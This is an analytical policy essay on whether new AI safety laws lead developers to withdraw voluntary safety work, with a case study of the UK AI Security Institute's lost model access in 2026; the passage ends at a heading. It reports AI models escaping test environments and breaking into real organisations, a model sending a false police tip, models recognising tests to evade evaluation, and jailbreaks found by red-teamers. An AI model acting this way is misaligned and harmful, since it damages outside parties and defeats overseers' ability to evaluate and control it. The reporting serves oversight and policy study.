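# Do new safety duties lead AI developers to withdraw voluntary safety services?

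## Voluntary safety services and why a legal duty might displace them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) do some safety work voluntarily. They let outsiders test models before release, pay people outside the company to find faults, publish promises about how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and give away software that other firms use to filter harmful content. Each of these is a *voluntary safety service*, meaning something a firm provides that helps others find or reduce risk and that the law does not require.

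Since 2024, legislators in the European Union and several US states have added *safety duties*, meaning legal obligations on a firm to reduce, test for, document or report risk. Most of the new duties fall on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A duty could lead firms to cut back the safety work they already do voluntarily, although one would expect it to add to that work. A firm that must now write reports for a regulator may stop answering outside researchers, or answer them only on terms that make the answers useless. *Withdrawal* here means ending a service, or narrowing its scope, its users or the right to publish findings so far that it no longer serves its purpose.

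Withdrawing voluntary safety services would matter because legal duties leave gaps. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that European law made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a study by the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the incident fell below their state's threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident. Limited, voluntary investigations took place anyway, and GovAI credits them with concrete lessons.

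Four kinds of service come up often. One is *external evaluation*, in which people outside a company test its models or safety practices. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with the center.

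*Red-teaming* is deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developer can fix the faults. A bug bounty invites outsiders to do this and pays them for each fault they find. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic invited researchers to attack its safeguards through the bounty platform HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many topics.

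Published safety commitments are promises that outsiders can hold a company to, if only by embarrassing it. Leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several have since published a *safety framework*, a document that states which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at given risk levels. Open safety tools are software that a developer gives away. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and use to sort text by a written policy. A small platform that can't train its own filter can run one of these models instead.

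In all four cases, the firm pays for the service, but much of the benefit goes to other people. This makes the service easy to cut when the firm has less reason of its own to provide it.

### The duties on frontier developers

| Duty | Date | Main requirements | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 | For the most powerful models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Optional |
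| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025; developers choose whether to sign | Detailed measures for meeting the Act; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Required of signatories, with exemptions |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury; whistleblower protection | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
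| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by mid-2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports on California's timetable | Required |
| US incident-reporting demand | 9 October 2026 | Disclose incidents involving models and remedy the harm | Not addressed |

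Most of these requirements come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments. CSIS finds broad agreement on safety frameworks and risk assessment, but much less on outside testing. Earlier versions of both RAISE and SB 53 required third-party evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement amid industry opposition. Third-party evaluation, the most valuable service on the list, therefore remains voluntary under the New York and California laws, and developers can decide whether to continue it.

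The last row of the table is at best a borderline safety duty, because it carries no stated penalty. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force (the administration calls AI "super intelligence") then declared that disclosing and remedying such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. Eight days later, the head of the task force still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Firms may still treat the demand as a real duty, because the government is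 also a customer and a regulator.

### Five routes to withdrawal

The most direct way a law can end a voluntary safety service is to prohibit it. A privacy statute might bar a company from scanning messages for abuse, or from sharing user conversations with researchers who study misuse, even if the company is still willing to do so. Rules that are not safety duties can have the same effect. In June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that, CSIS reports, blocked access to two Anthropic models for anyone who was not a US citizen. Read strictly, such an order excludes foreign testers as well as foreign customers.

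More often, the service stays lawful but becomes legally risky to provide. Once a duty exists, a red team's report may become evidence that the company knew of a risk it should have reduced or reported. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a candid incident report gives a plaintiff or prosecutor what they need, because it sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. His example is an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police then criticised the delay. A firm that looks less hard for incidents has fewer detection dates to explain.

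US officials came to take this worry seriously. In October the Super Intelligence Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By 12 November it was urging government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, so that companies would report them. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, attributes this to an unnamed official who said that existing standards might discourage firms from sharing important information. This is good evidence of what officials feared, but it does not show that any company had held back a report.

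A legal duty can also displace a voluntary service by occupying the staff who would provide it. The EU, California and New York set different reporting deadlines, and meeting each one requires lawyers and engineers who can reconstruct what a model did. In October 2026 three US agencies added voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis, after-action reports and stronger controls before a system resumes operation. The engineers who can do this work are largely the same ones who would otherwise prepare a model for outside testers. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue probably has enough money for both tasks, but it may not have enough qualified staff. If so, voluntary services should decline only until the company has hired more people, whereas a prohibition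 would last as long as the law does.

A firm may also act voluntarily to make regulation less likely, a reason that disappears once a law passes. This is the *pre-emption motive*, which is distinct from "preemption" in American law, where federal law overrides state law. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises as a promise of safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. The signatories later undertook to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of the task force, said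 that without a framework that gave the public confidence, there would be "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws that apply*. Michael speaks for the government and not for the firms, but his reasoning matches the pre-emption motive.

How much voluntary safety work developers drop after a new legal duty depends on how much further regulation they still fear. After SB 53, they could still expect laws in other states, a federal statute, or a stricter second version in California. The threat has if anything grown since. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they appear eager to use their majorities for oversight, including of AI. The original text of a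 federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, removing much of the threat that keeps voluntary work going in those areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that more protective state laws would stand under a revision that one of the bill's sponsors set out in November. That revision would therefore leave the threat of stricter state laws in place.

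Finally, a firm can leave the market, which ends its services there. In December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for the computer and communications industry, warned that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was arguing for a single national standard, so the forecast supported his case, and it was mainly about smaller businesses. A frontier developer has more to lose by leaving California than by complying there, and it is more likely to withdraw a free tool that earns no revenue than a flagship product.

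### Three routes the other way

A legal duty can protect a voluntary safety service if it also binds rivals, because a careful firm then no longer has to worry that a careless one will undercut it. This protects the firm only against rivals the law covers. SB 53 and RAISE apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations whose developers had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models exceeded the computing threshold in May 2026. The heavier European duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that covered about fifteen more models.

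A voluntary service may also count toward compliance with a legal duty. The European Code of Practice asks signatories for external evaluation, so a developer that already works with outside testers has done part of what the Code requires. That work counts for less where exemptions are wide. The Code lets a provider skip outside testing if its model resembles one already judged safe enough, or if it cannot find suitable experts. Strictly, using outside evaluators does not count toward compliance with SB 53, but a developer must state whether it used them, and some will not want to report that they did not.

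The third protection is shared capacity. The logs a company keeps to report incidents also help an outside evaluator reconstruct what a model did. A team hired to meet a legal deadline can run a bug bounty between deadlines. The same duty may well divert staff from voluntary services in its first year and lead the company to enlarge the team by the third.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that opening a model to outside testers costs a developer 4 units a year. The testing improves the developer's reputation with customers and recruits, which is worth 3 units, and makes legislators who see it feel less need to act, a pre-emption benefit worth 2. The total benefit of 5 units exceeds the cost by 1, so the developer provides the service.

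Now a law passes that has no provision on outside testing. The pre-emption value drops to zero, which leaves a benefit of 3 against a cost of 4. The developer drops the service, even though the law neither forbids it nor raises its cost. If the law instead lets outside testing count towards compliance, and that credit is worth 2, the benefit is 5 again and the developer keeps the service.

In general the firm keeps the service as long as

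reputation + remaining pre-emption value + compliance credit ≥ running cost + added liability.

The same calculation applies to the other routes. Expected legal costs of 1.5 would end the service in the original example even with the pre-emption value intact, because the total cost of 5.5 would exceed the benefit of 5. If a law removed only half the threat of regulation, the benefit and the cost would both be 4, and the developer would be indifferent. A service worth 5 in reputation alone would survive the loss of the pre-emption motive, so the services most at risk are those that few customers notice.

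The inequality leaves out the benefit to everyone else. A firm would drop outside testing to save itself 1 unit a year even if the testing saved the public 20. The law can still be worth having when this happens. If the duty itself is worth 30 to the public, the public still gains 10 after losing the benefit of the testing.

### Two formal models

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models the pre-emption motive mathematically, using the example of pollution. Identical firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and press for a law, which costs them a fixed amount. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the lobbying determines how strict the law will be. Finally, the firms compete in the market. Firms and consumers foresee the later stages when they make their earlier choices.

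The core of it fits in one line once the lobbying is left aside. Let the law give consumers a benefit B(law), let the firms' voluntary effort give them B(voluntary), and let K be the cost of organising. Consumers stay at home if

B(law) − B(voluntary) ≤ K.

The firms can head off a law without matching it, provided they do enough that the remaining gain to consumers is not worth the cost of a campaign. If a law would bring consumers 10 and the cost of organising, K, is 4 (invented numbers again), the firms can prevent it by providing 6. If K falls to 1, perhaps because a scandal has already brought consumers together, the firms must provide 9 and may prefer the law. If K is above 10, they provide nothing, since no law is coming.

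Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also looked at data on toxic chemical releases in US states. Releases fell faster where conservation groups had more members, and they used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. This supports the claim that the threat of regulation leads companies to make voluntary efforts. The claim that these efforts stop once the regulation passes rests more on the model than on the data. It also assumes that the political contest happens only once. If legislators can return with a stricter law, companies keep some of their motive for voluntary effort after the first law passes.

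A newer model deals with AI directly and finds a way for voluntary effort to fall at a firm that the law does not even bind. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, consider two companies in sequence: a developer that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The developer brings the technology to safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Either may walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version the payoffs are

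developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where δ is the developer's share of revenue, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and c₀ and c₁ are cost constants. The assumptions are that buyers pay more for safer products, that each further step in safety costs more than the last, and that nobody evades the minimum.

Suppose r and both cost constants equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the developer invests up to a safety level of 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875. If a rule then requires the specialist alone to ensure a level of 0.49, slightly below what the product reached before, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist earns 0.0049 by complying, barely enough to stay.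 The developer's payoff rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

The same formulas can give losses larger than 0.01. With an equal split of revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a requirement of 0.38 removes nearly a quarter of the safety that the market supplied without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires like this for every division of revenue except those where one side takes everything. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. The same pattern appears in their simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In one of these, with three specialists, a minimum on the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields.

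Rules that bind both companies work differently. If the law requires 0.5 of the developer and 1 of the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not have reached this outcome by agreement, because the specialist's promise would not be credible without the law: once the developer has invested, the specialist does better by cutting its own contribution. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms openly call for regulation.

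In the pollution model, firms spend money to prevent regulation, while in the AI model they may welcome it if it also binds their partners. AI developers have shown some of both attitudes. CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for frontier models in 2023, yet industry resisted the specific clauses in RAISE and SB 53 that would have made outside evaluation compulsory. The AI model is mildly reassuring about the duties in the table, since they all bind the developer and the dangerous design in that model is a weak rule that binds only downstream firms. But safety in the model is a single number that buyers can see and will pay for. Outside testing and free tools are hard to represent that way, because much of their value goes to people who buy nothing from the developer.

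### Crowding out, substitution and coincidence

If a voluntary service disappears within a year of a legal duty taking effect, the cause may be crowding out, substitution or coincidence. *Crowding out* means that the duty led the firm to withdraw a service it would otherwise have kept. Economists have measured crowding out among Indian companies that had been giving more to social causes than a new law required. *Substitution* means that a legally required service has replaced the voluntary one and does the same job. *Coincidence* means that the service would have ended anyway, because of a budget cut, a change of management, a better product or a political dispute, and the duty took effect at about the same time.

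The best way to tell whether a legal duty crowded out a voluntary service is to compare developers' behavior where the duty applies and where it does not. If developers outside the law cut the same service in the same months, the law is probably not the reason. Researchers can compare covered companies with those just under the revenue limit, or compare one company's conduct in countries with and without the duty. But there are so few frontier developers that a comparison may involve only two or three firms, each with its own troubles that could also explain a cut.

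The timing of a withdrawal can help show whether a legal duty caused it, and by which route. A firm that offered a service to pre-empt legislation can cut it back once a law passes. A firm that fears liability has reason to wait until the duty takes effect, which is also when a prohibition would start to apply. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a year before its effective date, so withdrawals of the first kind could appear well before the others. A service that was already shrinking before anyone proposed the law is unlikely to have been crowded out by any route.

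Firms' own explanations for cutting a safety service may be self-serving. A company may blame an unpopular cut on a law it dislikes, or on something else to stay on good terms with a regulator. Internal budgets and emails from before the decision are better evidence than a statement issued after it.

When a legally required service replaces a voluntary one, the two should be compared on what work they do, who gets access, to which model and at what stage, and whether they may publish their findings. An auditor under the Illinois law may have a firmer right of access than a volunteer evaluator had. But if the auditor only confirms that a developer followed its own written framework, while the evaluator used to attack the model itself and publish the results, part of the old service is lost.

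## The UK AI Security Institute's loss of early model access in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, founded in November 2023, that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Developers often give it access to these models before public release, although no law requires them to. In September 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Politico then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers. By mid-October the White House had reportedly reversed its position, and a British minister said that AISI was testing the latest models.

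Some British officials feared that AISI was losing its access for good. The American measures behind the episode restricted who could use a model, and the result looks like the withdrawal of a voluntary safety service under government pressure. But the measures did not require anyone to test or report on a model.

### How AISI gets access

AISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers. The Indian Express reports that AISI receives models before deployment under these agreements. AISI can get much deeper access than a customer does. It has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic also let government testers see the scores from its classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests and answers. With the scores, a tester can tell when a reworded attack came closer to succeeding, instead of learning only that the filter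 blocked it.

Early access has also helped the British government warn businesses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. AISI was the only non-American tester to get the model, according to the think tank CEPA, and it published an evaluation within a week. On 15 April the government passed AISI's findings on to company leaders in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026).

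The developer decides whether AISI sees a model and what to do about the results. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A peer replied that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had launched them anyway, according to the record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The peer wanted AISI to have statutory powers.

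*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. The government has not pressed for such a law. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a statute, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 12 October AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

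Some developers had also withheld models from the institute before any American official is known to have asked them to. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a parliamentary report from 2024, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. MPs found that it had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, and they wanted the government to name any company that had refused. The institute's lack of access to a model is therefore weak evidence of American interference.

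### The export restriction of June

Anthropic launched two closely related models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

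Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The order suspended access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026).

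*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says the Commerce Department acted after a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak in Fable 5. Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It also said other companies' models could do the same.

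On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restriction. His letter exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the export licence requirement. DW reported that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter changed nothing for Fable 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

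Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and international partners. The government therefore still had influence over who could use the model after the legal restriction had ended. AISI lost access only briefly, if at all. In late July it ran cyber tests using agents built on Mythos 5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and eWeek reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs.

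US officials were also making informal requests by then. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. One of the offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director, made the request about British testers in September.

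### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only. The Financial Times reported the following week that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI, although it had given access to similar American bodies. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of a model's pre-release evaluation. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also described it as a decision about a British safety review.

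In a September letter to the Commons Business and Trade Committee, however, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 and added that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, The Indian Express reports. This suggests that Anthropic withheld the model from all organisations outside the United States and did not single out AISI. The committee was already impatient with AISI. Its chair had complained on 7 September, in Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting.

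De Zoete also played down the loss. He wrote that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This is a lower standard than testing every important model, and de Zoete had an obvious interest in reassuring MPs. But he was in a position to know which models AISI had received, and his letter is the best public evidence of this.

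On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

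The report relied on that official and one other unnamed person, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government's only public comment was that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

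The reversal is no better documented. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeated the Telegraph's account that lobbying by Narayan had caused the reversal.

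Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", and he named Gemini 4 Argon. Google makes that model, and Politico's report was about Anthropic and OpenAI, so his example does not show that either company had resumed sharing. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and Narayan did not either. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

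Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. But those are the dates when the public learned of the two decisions, and the White House may have made its request well before 24 September. By then, AISI had already gone without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks. The public record confirms that AISI missed one model from one company, but not whether it also missed the three models of 22 September.

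OpenAI is clearly cooperating now. On 1 December AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that took five months to build. Both models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Even so, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a tester who skips one generation could miss a large gain in capability.

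There is less evidence about Anthropic. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI plans further tests of other companies' models. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations", which leaves open whether AISI has become one of them.

### Did the request cause the refusal?

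The evidence that the White House request led Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI is circumstantial, although LBC states the link as fact and may be right. Anthropic has given no public reason for its decision. In early September, before Politico's story, some Whitehall officials suspected an American request but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which describes a Financial Times report.

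The accounts of Politico's report give no date for the request. If it came after 1 September, it cannot explain a decision that Anthropic had already carried out. The senior official claimed that this was policy for every new frontier model, which would mean the request came earlier, but officials often describe a recent decision as standing policy.

Although OpenAI was one of the two companies that reportedly received the request, AISI tested its GPT-6 Astra before release, in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. OpenAI may not have received the request by then, or may have ignored it. US agencies may also have already finished with Astra, in which case sharing it with AISI would have been consistent with the policy as the official described it. No general ban on British testing was in force that week.

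The arrangement that remained from June may explain the refusal better than a new request from Washington does. When the export controls ended, Anthropic was widening access to Mythos 5 only in coordination with the government. In September it said much the same about Mythos 5.1, that it was coordinating with the government to reach more partners at home and abroad. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the companies' partner lists for their restricted models now need government approval. The White House says participation is voluntary. If CNBC's sources are right, Anthropic could have left AISI out without anyone in Washington mentioning it.

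Some form of US government influence is the most likely cause, as other explanations fit less well. AISI had published unflattering findings about Mythos 5, and Anthropic might have wanted to avoid more of them, but it would hardly have needed to exclude every organisation outside the United States to do so. Anthropic also does not seem to have lost interest in outside testing generally, since it gave the model to American testers and promised in the same month to let evaluators work inside the company. Dated correspondence between Anthropic and the White House would show whether the influence took the form that Politico described.

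### An export restriction and an informal request

The June directive was binding law, or at least Anthropic treated it as such. The technology policy database Digital Policy Alert classifies it as an export ban under international trade in its entry *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. The legal basis was doubtful. Export control experts told Dawn that the regulations do not cover remote access, which is how most people use these models. The government seems to have reasoned that letting a foreigner use the model counts as a "deemed export", a transfer of controlled technology that can happen within the United States. The Commerce Department imposed the restriction in an unpublished letter, without public consultation, and Anthropic complied the same day.

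The September request had no legal force, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously, because three months earlier the same administration had taken two of the company's models off the market within hours. In the previous section's inequality, the request weighed against sharing a model with AISI, since sharing now risked angering a government that could remove Anthropic's models again. That risk could easily outweigh the benefit to Anthropic of one more outside test.

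Neither measure was a safety duty, and existing safety duties cannot explain the loss of access. California's SB 53 and the European rules on general-purpose models were already in force when Anthropic gave AISI three new models to test earlier in the year. Neither law gives a company a reason to accept American testers and refuse British ones. The closest thing to a new duty was the US demand for incident reports, made on 9 October. Two days later, the Telegraph reported that British access was back.

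The case is therefore not an example of crowding out, and it is weak evidence on whether a duty to test models would lead developers to drop the testing they already do voluntarily. It is better evidence about prohibition, since the June order immediately ended access for everyone it covered, including people who had nothing to do with the government's concern. It also shows that a service can return quickly when the obstacle lies outside the firm. AISI still had its staff and agreements, so access could resume once the White House withdrew its objection. Official relief similarly restored a service that American credit rating agencies had withdrawn. A developer that had disbanded the team working with AISI would have needed much longer to restore access.

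A British law compelling access could have stopped Anthropic from refusing AISI for its own reasons. But once the June directive was issued, the law would have left the company with incompatible orders from two governments, and Anthropic could have avoided the conflict by not offering the model in Britain.

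## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Private research groups had more access to Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2026 than at the start of 2025, even though safety duties had taken effect in Europe and California in the meantime, and Illinois had approved compulsory audits. Anthropic gave one group nearly the same access as its own risk staff had. OpenAI admitted four groups on narrower terms, and one of them soon complained publicly. One kind of external evaluation stopped temporarily at Anthropic in the summer of 2026, after accidents in the company's own tests.

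### Access before the summer of 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, initially had no right of access to AI companies' models or information. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots. The companies provided computing credits and some non-public access, but had not formally committed to continue. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, had tested GPT-4 on similar terms. The Center warned that a reliable judgment of the launched model would require its staff to work with the final version and do their own fine-tuning (extra training to find out what the model could learn to do).

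By 2025 OpenAI routinely let outsiders test models before release. It said in a survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests in areas including long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The evaluators used their own methods, but OpenAI checked their write-ups for confidentiality and accuracy before publication.

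Evaluators often had little time. Some developers gave them no access before release and others less than a week, though a few assessments lasted more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, received one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model in February. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes these dates from Anthropic's documentation and adds that the model recognised tests so often that Apollo could not properly evaluate its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend.

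More days with the same model would not have solved that problem. Apollo Research (2026) pointed out in May that a model that can both deceive and recognise a test could behave well for the evaluator and differently afterwards. It argued that evaluators needed to examine models from the inside. It also argued for outside reviews of training runs, in which an evaluator would inspect confidential training material and publish only a conclusion, so that the developer gained credibility without revealing secrets. Apollo's argument depends on many developers taking part, because evaluators can afford to build the necessary expertise only if they can use it at several companies.

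Anthropic had begun to go further before any of the summer's incidents. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot risk report for the company, and it says the evidence included test results, an alignment audit and observations of models in use. In March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Two weeks later it published an account of how a METR staff member had spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, according to METR's list of its publications.

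Anthropic did not insist on flattering results. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report's section on AI systems that do AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

However, audits still usually took place after a developer had finished a model and shortly before its release, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*. At that stage an evaluator can no longer catch a fault as it develops in training or see how the company has been using the model internally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, said that outside assessments could complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it.

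### The halt in cyber testing

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities, citing incidents in its own tests. A week later, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic described the halt in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and has since resumed the evaluations. The halt may not have covered every tester, since AISI ran tests with Mythos 5 in late July.

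On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had identified similar incidents, in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Testers often lower a model's safeguards to measure its full capabilities, and a mistake in the test environment can then harm people outside the test. Pausing tests until the environment is secure is a reasonable safety measure, even though outsiders temporarily lose a way to find risks.

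California's reporting duty was probably not the reason Anthropic halted the evaluations, since Anthropic resumed them while the duty was still in force. The duty does, however, give a company a reason to run fewer dangerous tests.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

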